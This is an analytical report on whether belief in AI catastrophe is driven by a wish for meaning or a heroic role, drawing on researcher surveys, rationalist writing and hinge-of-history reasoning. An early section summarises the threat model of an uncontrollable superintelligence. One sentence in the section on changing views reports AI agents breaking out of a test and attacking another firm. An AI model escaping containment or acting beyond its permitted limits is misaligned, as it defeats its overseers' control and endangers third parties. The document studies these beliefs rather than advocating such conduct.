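# Meaning, significance and heroic purpose as motives for believing in AI catastrophe

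## What is the claim that AI doom gives its believers a purpose?

An AI catastrophe is an event in which advanced artificial intelligence wipes out humanity or permanently takes away its control of the future. Many AI researchers give such an event a probability well above zero, and a smaller group of people have built their careers around preventing it. For at least ten years, critics have offered the psychological explanation that this belief appeals to people because it makes them matter. If the world may end soon and a few clever people might save it, then being one of them is about the most important thing anyone could be. The purpose hypothesis, as this report calls it, is that people come to believe in AI catastrophe, or go on believing in it, partly because the belief gives them meaning, importance or a heroic role. This is a claim about causes, so evidence can count for or against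 it.

### What believers hold, and who they are

The usual argument for AI doom goes roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build AI that outdoes people at every kind of thinking. Engineers train such a system until it behaves well rather than writing its goals by hand, and good behaviour in training does not guarantee what it will pursue once it is powerful. Most goals it could have would harm people as a side effect, because achieving them would use materials and energy that people need to live. People could not stop a system that plans far better than they do.

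Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, gave the starkest version of the case for AI doom in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the reviewer finds that the book barely defends two further premises: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without long-term goals of its own, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. Belief in AI doom varies in degree. The reviewer, for example, grants that a superintelligence could kill everyone and thinks that nobody should build one, but is unsure whether it would want to kill everyone.

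People in the field call a person's stated probability of AI catastrophe their p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists several, including Yudkowsky's at over 95% and those of three deep-learning pioneers, Yoshua Bengio at 20%, Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% and Yann LeCun at under 0.01%. These figures are second-hand, and the people listed don't all mean the same thing by "doom". *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain*, in International Business Times, quotes Hinton as saying that a 10% chance within a decade is not unreasonable, but that nobody knows how to estimate it.

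The best figures for the wider field come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, describes in detail. In December 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues, and it analysed 1,580 replies. It asked for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents said at least 10%. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on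 anything.

Some researchers distrust the AI Impacts survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them already adopt the doomer's point of view. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four wordings drew similar answers that year, and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The similar answers are some evidence against his objection, but the completion rate leaves out people who, like Dietterich, answered no questions. There may be many of them, since only 2,778 of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited that year took part.

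*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 and asked them to name, in their own words, their biggest worry about AI rather than estimate probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first, at 10.6%, and a further 4% named alignment and control (whether AI systems pursue what people want and stay under human direction), which overlaps with what believers in catastrophe fear. The two surveys do not contradict each other, since a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about fake news. But something besides a probability estimate must make catastrophe a person's central concern, and the purpose hypothesis offers one candidate.

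Some heads of AI laboratories share the concern. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists an estimate of the risk from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of 10–25%. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, identified as the company's head of alignment in Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), publicly backed him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%.

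*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, reports chances above 10% of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years from most of the AI risks it covers. This figure does not belong with those above, because "catastrophic" here falls far short of extinction. The study's examples are a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, which would still be terrible.

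### Cegłowski's talk

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and essayist, did much to popularize the purpose hypothesis with a talk at a conference in Zagreb in October 2016. The talk criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Its text is on Cegłowski's site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016), subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended it again in 2026.

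He says he is making two separate cases, and illustrates the difference with people in robes who come to the door and announce that a UFO is on its way. One can take the inside view and examine their arguments, or take the outside view, notice the robes and the remote compound, and conclude that this is a cult even if one can't think of a flaw in the argument.

Cegłowski's inside arguments are about machines and don't depend on anyone's psychology. He argues that nobody can define intelligence well enough to say that it can be maximised. Nor does being clever give power over the less clever, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into its carrier and the Australian army lost a campaign against emus. Complex minds probably have complex motives, so a brilliant machine whose only goal is making paper clips is unlikely. Much of human intelligence lies in civilisation as a whole, and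 no isolated machine could reproduce that. Finally, he adds that the neural networks of 2016 could not be improved by tinkering with them, only by retraining. This last point is now dated. Klainerman, himself a sceptic, notes that systems such as the 2025 Darwin Gödel Machine can propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at further changes, though he denies that this amounts to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

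Cegłowski, writing as an outsider, argues that fear of AI gives believers a heroic role. Under the heading "Grandiosity" he quotes Bostrom on the unimaginable number of happy lives at stake, and remarks that this is a heavy load for a twenty-year-old developer. On this reasoning, if trillions of future beings are at stake, AI research matters more than malaria or war, and working on anything else is irrational. He calls the next step "megalomania", in which clever people decide that they had better take charge of the world before a machine does. In "Religion 2.0" he argues that believers imagine building a god, so that even committed atheists "can rationalize their way into the comforts of faith". This faith, he says, comes with urgency, appeals for money and several kinds of immortality. He says the result is a comic-book ethics in which everyone wants to be Batman and a few lone heroes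 save the universe.

Cegłowski mostly treats grandiosity as an effect of the belief, whereas the purpose hypothesis requires it to be a cause. He introduces the outside case by asking what kind of person sincere belief turns you into. He reverses this causal direction in only a few places, including the phrase about the comforts of faith and his remark that the arguments appeal to religious instincts and are therefore hard to uproot once they take hold. He also mentions motives unrelated to purpose, namely that AI risk is fun to think about and that outlandish ideas earn credit among enthusiasts. He offers good hypotheses, but he supports them with anecdotes and jokes, as is normal in a conference talk, and does not measure anyone's motives.

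The science writer Philip Ball makes a more guarded version of the claim in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026). He argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men who make things beyond ordinary comprehension, and that these men "now seem to believe this myth themselves". In his account, they imply that AI is so dangerous because it is the product of their special genius. Ball writes "seem" and confines the point to the industry. His believers are important because they made something capable of causing a disaster, not because they will avert one, as Cegłowski's hero does. That role fits a chief executive better than a volunteer who has never trained a model.

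### Four ways a motive could work

The psychological mechanism critics usually have in mind is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach. A person can do this without lying or ignoring facts. She accepts weak evidence for the conclusion she wants, demands much stronger evidence for objections, and stops looking once she has the answer she hoped for. People usually don't hope for catastrophe, so the purpose hypothesis has to say that the believer wants the importance that comes with the danger, and that this desire affects her beliefs more than the ordinary wish that nobody should die.

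A wish for purpose could affect who takes up AI risk as a cause or a career, what probability they assign to catastrophe, whether they keep the belief when they meet evidence or arguments against it, and how much they sacrifice for it. The first effect doesn't require motivated reasoning, because someone who wants important work may compare the available causes, weigh the arguments fairly and choose AI risk.

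Ines, an invented example, is twenty-nine and tests billing software for an insurance company, a job she finds pointless. A friend takes her to a meeting about AI risk, and within a year she works for a small group that audits AI models, because for the first time her work seems to matter. Her wish for purpose was a large part of why she joined, but it did not affect her estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. She had put that at 10% the week before the meeting, after reading about a survey, and two years of study lowered it to 8%. In her fourth year she meets an objection that by her own standards should lower it to 2%. By then her friendships and self-respect depend on the work, and she finds a reason to set the objection aside. Later, several colleagues resign in protest at a contract with an AI company and urge her to follow, but she stays. The motive that brought her in makes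 this particular sacrifice harder, because the job gives her a sense of purpose.

If a questionnaire showed that newcomers had felt adrift before they joined, that would be true of Ines, but it wouldn't explain her 10% estimate. A psychologist who watched her dismiss the objection in year four would have good evidence of motivated reasoning at that point, but none about how she came to believe. A journalist who judged people's belief by resignations would take her for a lukewarm believer and wrongly conclude that she had no great need for meaning.

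*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event at Harvard gave a mean p(doom) of 50.5%, against 16.2% among the AI researchers whom AI Impacts polled in 2023. This gap doesn't show that the AI-risk scene inflates people's estimates. The audience answered before the event began, and the paper lists self-selection first among the likely reasons for the gap, along with changes to the question and the two years between the surveys. People who already think the danger is high are more likely to attend, which could be true even if nobody in the audience needed a purpose.

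### The rival explanation

A much simpler explanation is that a person reads the arguments, looks at what AI systems do, concludes that the danger is real and goes to work on it. The work then gives her life a purpose, as nursing or firefighting might. Under either explanation, she thinks catastrophe is likely and finds her work deeply meaningful, so researchers cannot tell the two apart by interviewing committed believers. They could get better evidence by measuring people's need for purpose before they hear the arguments, or by raising or lowering that need in an experiment and then asking how likely they think catastrophe is.

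Existing survey figures limit how much a desire for purpose could explain. Half of the researchers who answered an AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10% or more, though answering it gave them no heroic role. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports an October 2026 poll in which 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, and most members of the public have no part in preventing it. Answering a poll takes little effort, so this shows little about how deeply people hold the belief, but it does make it hard to argue that they need the promise of a heroic role before they will take the idea seriously.

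Changes over time are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The researchers' median doubled between 2023 and 2024, and the year by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2047 to 2042, according to Portfolio. AI systems plainly improved over that year, but it is hard to see why the researchers' need for purpose would have grown so much. Individuals have changed their views too. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That same year, NDTV reports, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked another AI firm. Still, fashion can spread through a profession at the same time as evidence, and different people answer each survey.

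The hypothesis is therefore most plausible as an explanation of estimates far above the field's, such as 50% or 95%, and of why some people reorganise their lives around a probability while others merely hold it. Even in these cases, there are other possible explanations. If the arguments are good, the people who have studied them longest might well give the highest estimates. A third factor could also produce both the belief and the search for meaning. Someone who likes following abstract arguments to the end may find the case for catastrophe convincing and, for the same reason, find work on billing software unsatisfying. And because the hypothesis covers only part of the cause, both accounts can be true of one person. Ines reached 10% by reading, and in her fourth year she has stayed at 8% because she could not bear to leave.

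## What heroic role does AI-risk culture offer?

If people take up AI risk in order to matter, the culture around it must offer them a way to do so. Two overlapping communities built much of that culture. The rationalists gathered around the Sequences, Yudkowsky's blog posts on how to think better, and the forum LessWrong. Effective altruists try to use evidence and arithmetic to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, finds an implicit promise in the Sequences that readers who learn the art of thinking can join a small elite shaping the future of humanity, but says this isn't true.

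### Heroic responsibility

The best-known statement of the role comes from Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which rewrites the boy wizard as a keen student of science and reasoning. In chapter 75 Hermione, who is trying to stop bullying at the school, says she would have told Professor McGonagall and let her take care of it. Harry replies that this is the usual sort of responsibility and that a heroine needs another kind. The LessWrong forum's reference page *Heroic Responsibility* quotes his speech, in which heroic responsibility means that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". He says that Hermione can't excuse herself by pointing to the school rules, to whoever is in charge, or even to having tried her best, and that her job isn't finished until the other girls are permanently safe.

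When a nurse notices that a doctor has prescribed a dangerous dose, her ordinary duty is to tell him and make a note of it. If he ignores her and the patient dies, most people would blame him. A nurse with heroic responsibility checks whether he changed the dose, finds another doctor if he didn't, and keeps going until the patient is out of danger. Ordinary duty comes with a job and requires particular actions, so a person can finish it or hand it to someone else. Heroic responsibility is for the outcome, and nobody can complete it by following a procedure. This may take one long evening for a patient, but it could take the rest of her life if the outcome is the survival of humanity.

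HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes* quotes a milder reading from a reader's comment, part of a discussion whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed. The reader argues that whose fault something is doesn't matter, and that responsibility refers to "what you are willing to do about it". Read this way, Harry's speech mostly advises against assuming that somebody else is dealing with the problem. Defenders of the idea like to cite E. D. Morel, a shipping clerk who noticed that his firm carried guns and manacles to the Congo and brought back rubber. Nobody had asked him to investigate, but he did, and he spent years campaigning against what he found. Still, Harry does say "always your fault", and readers prone to guilt will probably remember that part.

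Heroic responsibility doesn't require the hero to be right. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* (2025) points out that a James Bond villain also takes heroic responsibility, since he picks an audacious goal, ignores social disapproval and does what it takes. Some critics say much the same of the people who run AI laboratories.

The theme runs through nearly two decades of the community's writing. LessWrong lists Yudkowsky's "Shut up and do the impossible!" from 2008, Soares's "On saving the world" from 2014 and several posts from 2026. The list also includes a 2017 essay called "Against responsibility". *Path to victory*, a plan for AI safety on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that very few people or groups could take heroic responsibility for the whole problem. This caution is sensible, but it also makes the role more flattering to people who think they could take it on.

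### How a tiny probability becomes a career

Effective altruists reach a similar conclusion by calculation. They advise people to compare careers by the difference each would make, based on how large a problem is, how many people already work on it and how much one more person could achieve. For extinction risks, the simplest version of this calculation multiplies the reduction in the probability of extinction by the number of lives at stake.

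Ines, the invented software tester, left insurance for a small group that audits AI models. Suppose the group has twenty staff, and that ten years of its work would lower the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.99%. With eight billion people alive, that reduction of one in ten thousand would save 800,000 lives in expectation, or 40,000 for each member of staff. If Ines had stayed in insurance and given $5,000 a year to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000, she would have saved ten lives in the same decade. On these numbers, her new job saves four thousand times as many lives in expectation.

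Ines might worry that someone else would have taken the job. If the next candidate would have done it 90% as well, she adds only a tenth of the value, or 4,000 lives, which is still four hundred times as many as the donations would save. If she also counts future people, and assumes that a surviving humanity would have 100 trillion descendants, each member's share rises from 40,000 lives to 500 million, before discounting for the next candidate.

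This whole calculation depends on the one-in-ten-thousand reduction, which Ines has no way to measure. Suppose the true figure is one in a billion. If she counts only people alive today, her share falls to less than half a life, and she should have stayed in insurance and donated. If she counts the 100 trillion, her share is still 5,000 lives, and the job is still the better choice. With a number that large, almost any plan that might help at all looks worthwhile, so she can't use the calculation to judge whether a plan is good. The calculation also assumes that the work helps. If the audits reassured governments about a dangerous model, by the same multiplication she would be one of the most harmful people alive.

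People can accept this reasoning without wanting to be heroes. Someone who cares about others and finds the numbers plausible has a reason to change jobs, and might find the importance of the work a burden. But the reasoning is especially appealing to people who want to matter.

The calculation also affects which beliefs should attract such a person. Her importance depends on how much she can reduce the risk, not on p(doom) alone. There is little for her to prevent if catastrophe is very unlikely, and little she can do if it is nearly certain. Wanting to be important should therefore lead her to overrate her ability to help and to believe in a danger that is serious but preventable. It would not obviously lead her to a p(doom) of 95%. Ines can lower her estimate from 10% to 8% and feel just as important, provided she still believes the audits work.

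### What the role costs

Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, wrote a series of posts called *Replacing Guilt* to help people with one consequence of this outlook, which is working mainly out of guilt or shame. He says this is common, "especially among effective altruists", and that it is unhealthy and inefficient. Some people feel guilty whenever they stop before they fall over from exhaustion. He does not lower the standard, however. Near the end of the series, he writes that nature will measure us only by what actually happens, and that all anyone needs to do is take whichever available action seems most likely to lead to a good future. This is close to Harry's view of outcomes, but without the blame.

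Effective altruists who write about burnout offer several explanations for it. One is that people mistake the values they think they should have for the ones that motivate them. For example, a woman who loves painting and designing games learns that everyone might die and is frightened into concluding that nothing else matters. She changes her career, friends and hobbies accordingly. Her new life serves her concern for others and her fear of death but neglects her love of beauty and novelty, and after a few years she can hardly make herself do anything. Another explanation is that a person who feels responsible for the fate of the world but can barely affect it will soon feel inadequate.

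Even in these discussions, some people defend heroic responsibility. They argue that most people are capable of more than society encourages them to attempt, and that some problems are so large that nobody will solve them without giving up much of their life to the work. They admit that most heroes come to unhappy ends, and that for every hero who is remembered, many others gave up as much and achieved nothing. They advise people to take on the role only for things they truly care about, and only after learning to live with failure.

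A separate objection is that the role makes people reason worse. If a hundred people each solve 1% of a problem, together they solve all of it. If each of them instead tries to solve the whole problem alone and manages 0.01%, 99% is left undone. Critics within effective altruism say heroic responsibility has roughly this second result in practice. People leave useful jobs because they can't see how the job would fix everything. They cut corners because the matter is urgent, and they look down on management and maintenance. They also talk themselves into long shots because a 1% chance of success would justify the attempt, when the real chance is nearer one in a million.

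The reply is that the world suffers far more from people who take too little responsibility, and that their failures are harder to see because they are failures to act. On this view, caution also harms people, and most people prefer a small certain good to a larger uncertain one. Some effective altruists even complain that their movement has too little heroic ambition, which suggests that not everyone in it is carried away by its importance. Neither side has data. The critics' point about long shots seems to me the strongest, because it describes motivated reasoning about the quantity that Ines could not measure.

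Discussions of burnout in these communities rely on personal acquaintance, so they don't show whether people there burn out more than social workers or nurses do. Exhaustion is at least some evidence about sacrifice, the fourth route by which a motive might work. People do give up sleep, hobbies and friends for the cause, but they could do so out of guilt or fear rather than a wish to be important.

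Holly Elmore, who campaigns against the building of superintelligence, writes in *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility* that she often feels as though saving the world is her job and therefore within her power. This feels like compassion and duty, she says, but it is "actually a delusion of omnipotence", and it is seductive because it promises that victory is achievable. When she lets go of it, she cries because everyone might die even if she does her best, and then she goes back to work more calmly. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* also calls it delusional to work on AI danger in the belief that one can fix it single-handedly, and notes that people sometimes call this attitude heroic responsibility.

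By her own account, Elmore still believes in the danger after she stops feeling that she could keep everyone safe. If she believed in it because it made her a hero, her belief should weaken when she no longer feels like one. This is one woman's report about herself, and she does not give up meaning altogether, since she finds satisfaction in protecting others as best she can. Still, it suggests that people can believe in catastrophe without believing they have the power to stop it.

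### Duty without victory

Yudkowsky separated the two more drastically. In a 2022 LessWrong post, usually called "Death with Dignity", he wrote that humanity would not solve the problem of aligning AI and should aim to die with slightly more dignity. Parts of the post were an April Fool's joke, including the title's announcement of a new strategy for his institute, but the pessimism was serious. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish summarizes Yudkowsky's practical advice as maximizing the log odds of humanity's survival.

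The odds of survival are the chance that humanity survives divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. If someone's work doubles the odds, a 50% chance of survival rises to about 67%, and a 1% chance rises to about 2%. The first increase in probability is about seventeen times as large as the second, but the increases in log odds are equal. Someone who is almost sure that everyone will die can therefore still do work that counts as much, by this measure, as it would in a more hopeful world, and their duty to do it stays the same even when they no longer expect to succeed.

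*MIRI's Death with Dignity, but in 80 seconds* describes three ways to keep going when nothing one can do makes survival likely. The first is to change one's psychology, which people rarely manage. The second is to change one's beliefs and decide that something one can do does make survival likely. The author calls this "hope" and describes it as a popular trick among AI doomers. The third, Yudkowsky's, is to change the goal from survival to improving the odds of it. The second is plainly motivated reasoning, which the author, a member of the community, accuses other members of. It makes them more optimistic, so if the author is right, the need for a worthwhile task lowers some believers' estimates of the risk.

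Ladish dislikes the slogan for a related reason. He finds it demotivating and depressing, and doubts it would help him do his best work. He prefers a card player's phrase for playing as if the card you need might still turn up. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, did not give up either. It says that in 2021 and 2022 it kept looking for more promising plans, gave some support to its older research programmes and wrote up its views for others.

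I don't think the post rules out heroism as a motive for the belief. Few people would choose a story in which the hero loses, but a last stand is also a heroic role, and someone who needed to keep fighting might create a new measure of success that gives full credit to the losing side. An honest pessimist who wanted his colleagues to keep working might do the same. If the purpose hypothesis can explain both the hero who expects to win and the one who expects to die, neither kind of text can do much to confirm it.

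### Recruits who want a part

The rationalist community has produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with such groups, along with others who knew the community's early days. The interviewees included Brennan's exes, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. People who might have refused an outsider talked because they knew Brennan, but this also makes the sample far from random.

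Leverage Research, an independent organization, set out to build a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers lived together, and mostly socialized and dated within the group. Some spent many hours at a time analyzing one another's minds in what they called debugging sessions. They began to think that mental processes could pass between people, and metaphorically called these processes "demons". Many eventually came to believe that the occult was a real force, and rival factions used rituals to fight each other. Teams with a practical goal, such as the one that developed a cryptocurrency, tended to stay saner.

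The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists who hope to transcend human limits through technology, and Brennan reports that they have been linked to six violent deaths. Brennan mainly blames their version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, which led them to conclude that one should always escalate when threatened. Brennan calls this account speculative because there are no former members to interview.

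According to Brennan, people who come to the community through the Sequences often want to be in a cult, though not to be exploited. They want a trustworthy authority to correct their thinking until they are perfect and then give them a role in the grand plan to save humanity. They are disappointed to find ordinary people muddling through. The Zizians and the Leverage researchers, Brennan says, "felt like heroes", like some of the most important people who had ever lived. An interviewee who knew the Zizians explains the appeal as "a story in which they matter". Even guilt appealed to them, because it let them see themselves as people who would sacrifice everything for their beliefs.

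Brennan's article is the best evidence so far that a wish for a heroic role affects who joins and how much they give. It is much weaker evidence about what people believe, because Brennan doesn't trace anyone's p(doom), and part of the article describes the belief coming first and creating the need for a role. In that example, someone becomes convinced that AI will soon kill everyone unless people make a heroic effort. Being a nurse or a novelist then seems pointless, but she lacks the skills for technical research or policy, so she attaches herself to any project that might help. Brennan also blames isolation, the habit of acting on long chains of abstract reasoning, and the desperate circumstances of many recruits, some of whom had no money and nowhere else to go.

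Mike Blume's history shows that a heroic motive alone does little to determine how a person fares. He was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, a shared house meant to recruit talented young rationalists. He got himself out of bed in the mornings by reflecting that the whole future of the observable universe depended on his learning to program. He did learn to program, his mood improved, and he now works as a programmer and donates to charities for AI safety and global health. Brennan calls this a common path for rationalists, and thinks Blume fared well because his friends turned his idealism towards ordinary skills.

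These stories don't show how many people join because they want a part in saving the world. Ten interviews centred on groups that went wrong would reveal dramatic motives even if most members had come for the arguments or the company. One of Brennan's interviewees suspects that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. The popularity of Harry's speech doesn't show why readers liked it either, and millions of people enjoy stories about heroes without changing careers because of them.

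Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist bloggers, had answered a broader version of the charge years earlier. In *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* he compares people who accuse rationalists of arrogance, or of founding a religion, with people who tell economists that humans aren't perfectly rational. In both cases, he argues, the experts already know the criticism and often made it first. He says rationalists have studied the movements that went wrong before them, keep public lists of their own mistakes and try to do the opposite. He still expects them to make terrible mistakes, but mostly new ones. A commenter objected that he was attacking a straw man, and Alexander replied that people really did send him these criticisms.

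He was writing about rationalism in general, not cults or AI, but his point applies here too. Soares, Elmore and Brennan all criticize the heroic role from within, so outsiders who point it out are telling them nothing new. But their criticism doesn't remove the danger, especially for a newcomer who reads the thrilling chapter long before the warnings. In 2025 Brennan still felt the need to ask rationalists not to act as though people's lives are pointless if they can't work in AI safety.

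## Why do people so often think they live at history's turning point?

The calculation that credited Ines with hundreds of millions of lives depends on when she lives. She can save 100 trillion descendants only if people alive now decide whether those descendants will exist. A clerk in a quieter century would be credited with far fewer lives. Someone who wants to matter as much as possible therefore has a motive to believe that the decisive moment is now. Many people in earlier centuries also believed that they lived at the decisive moment.

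The American scholar Jib Fowles named this tendency "chronocentrism" in 1974, meaning the belief that one's own times matter more than any others. The writer Tom Standage defines it as "the egotism that one's own generation is poised on the very cusp of history" (quoted in a blog post by the economist Bellemare, 2013). Scholars also use the word for the narrower habit of ignoring older work. Rock (2005), in *Chronocentrism and British criminology*, combined a citation study with observations from criminologists and found that they tend to ignore anything more than about fifteen years old. Forgetting the past probably makes it easier to believe that the present will decide the future, since people who have never heard of earlier turning points will be more impressed by their own.

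In April 2022 Pew Research Center asked 10,156 American adults whether "we are living in the end times", and 39% said that we are. The phrase is strongly associated with Christian prophecy, and agreement ranged from 76% in historically Black Protestant churches to 23% among people with no religion. The phrase also sets no date. Only 10% of Americans thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime, so most of the 39% either had some other end in mind or weren't confident of seeing it. Living in the end times also doesn't give anyone the power to change how they turn out. The poll is good evidence that many people think their era is special, but we can infer little from it about how many think they could decide its outcome.

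People who believe they live at history's turning point often say so to make others act. In the third century BC the statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to crush the rival Chinese states at once, because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, by the philosopher MacAskill (2020), gives this as an example of bias, but Li Si was partly right, since Qin united China in 221 BC and emperors ruled there, with interruptions, for the next two thousand years. MacAskill's earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), quotes John Adams, later the second US president, as saying that America's new institutions would last for thousands of years and that a bad start would be almost impossible to correct, though it is too early to tell whether he was right.

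In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, wrongly told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. He said young men would bear the responsibility, perhaps alone, because they were the ones who flew. The speech appears in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), a sceptical essay by Ben Landau-Taylor. A wish to be the hero doesn't explain Baldwin's prediction very well, since he was in his sixties and gave the decisive role to other people.

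### Why the present looks decisive

One explanation is that people know their own crises and inventions in detail, take past ones for granted and can't picture future technologies. MacAskill calls this salience, but his evidence is the quotation from Li Si. He also suspects confirmation bias, including in himself. He would like the world to do much more about extinction, even if the risk is low, so it would suit him if other people thought the risk was high. This could be motivated reasoning, but the motive would be to protect humanity rather than to feel important.

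The closest thing to a measurement of this tendency is research on the "end of history illusion". The psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that people of all ages say they have changed a lot in the past ten years but expect to change little in the next ten. People even overpay for future chances to enjoy what they like now. Bellemare takes this as strong evidence for chronocentrism, but that reads too much into a study of people's own personalities and tastes, not their views of history. The subjects also expected little change, whereas people who believe in AI catastrophe expect drastic change.

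None of this tests whether people believe in a turning point because they want to matter. MacAskill's 2019 post contains a hint. It is about longtermists, who think the effects of our actions on the very distant future matter most. His impression is that many longtermists he knows would put the chance that this is the most influential century ever above 30%. He finds this odd, because the importance of the distant future doesn't imply that the present has unusual power over it. A desire for importance would explain why the two beliefs go together, but so would selection, since people who think the future matters enormously but that nobody can do much about it yet have little reason to join a movement.

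### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought that humanity was passing through the most dangerous period of its history, that it would survive if it acted wisely over the next few centuries, and that our descendants could then settle other parts of the galaxy. He had made a similar claim in 1984. MacAskill points out that Parfit asserted this in his books without arguing for it.

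Others have argued that we do live at a turning point. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, with almost two-thirds of it from misaligned AI. He expects the danger to pass if humanity becomes wiser in time. This matters to his argument because if the risk stayed this high, humanity would not last long and there would be no great future to save. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in a 2021 series of blog posts that this could be the most important century, mainly because AI might automate scientific research and bring on a radically different future within decades. Bostrom and Yudkowsky make the stronger claim that the first superintelligence could permanently impose its goals on the whole accessible universe.

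To make the idea precise enough to assess, MacAskill measures a person's influence by how much good they could expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort directly rather than investing it for later. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed all of history but had no way of knowing it would not count as influential. MacAskill chose this definition because he wanted to know whether altruists should spend now or save. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries, so spending now makes sense only if the present offers very unusual opportunities.

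William MacAskill defines the hinge claim as the claim that we are among the most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. To set a prior, the probability before looking at the evidence, he treats each of us as a random draw from all those people. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

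MacAskill thinks the claim that we live at the hinge of history is "fishy", because bad reasoning is a much likelier explanation for why we seem to. Improbability alone isn't the problem, since any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely. But if someone deals a whole pack in perfect order, the sensible conclusion is that nobody shuffled it. He argues that people have no good record of judging the importance of historical events and have sometimes been badly wrong. In his 2019 post, he cites trains, bicycles and nuclear power as technologies whose dangers people exaggerated. He admits that these are just anecdotes, and says he'd love to see a thorough study of how often people overreact and underreact.

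### How much the starting point matters

Suppose humanity will last for 100 centuries and exactly one of them is the turning point. Before we look at any evidence, the chance that it's this century is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Then suppose the evidence we have, such as nuclear weapons, fast progress in AI and worried experts, is 50 times as likely to appear in the turning-point century as in an ordinary one. The odds become 50 to 99, and the probability rises to 50 divided by 149, or about 34%.

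With a different number of centuries, the same evidence leads somewhere else entirely:

| Centuries in total | Chance before the evidence | Evidence 3 times likelier | 50 times likelier | 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 25% | 85% | 92% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.9% | 34% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

MacAskill says that a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance provides a factor of roughly 3, and that the conventional threshold for "decisive" evidence is 100. He doubts that informal arguments about future technology deserve much more weight than a good trial. The bottom right-hand figure is his own illustration from 2019, when he put the chance that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1% and called those numbers "very made-up". Two people who agree about everything in AI research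 could still arrive at 92% and 0.1% because they disagree about how long humanity might last.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill is discussing a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present was a hinge because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity does survive, in vast numbers, so anyone who knew she lived at the hinge, as he defines it, would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

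Without that assumption, the prior is very different. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that there will be a million centuries, counting this one. If this century is the last, it is certainly the most influential one left. If there are a million, the chance is one in a million. Averaging these two chances, weighted by how likely each case is, gives just over 10%. It would be a mistake to average the number of centuries first, which gives about 900,000, and conclude that the chance is one in 900,000.

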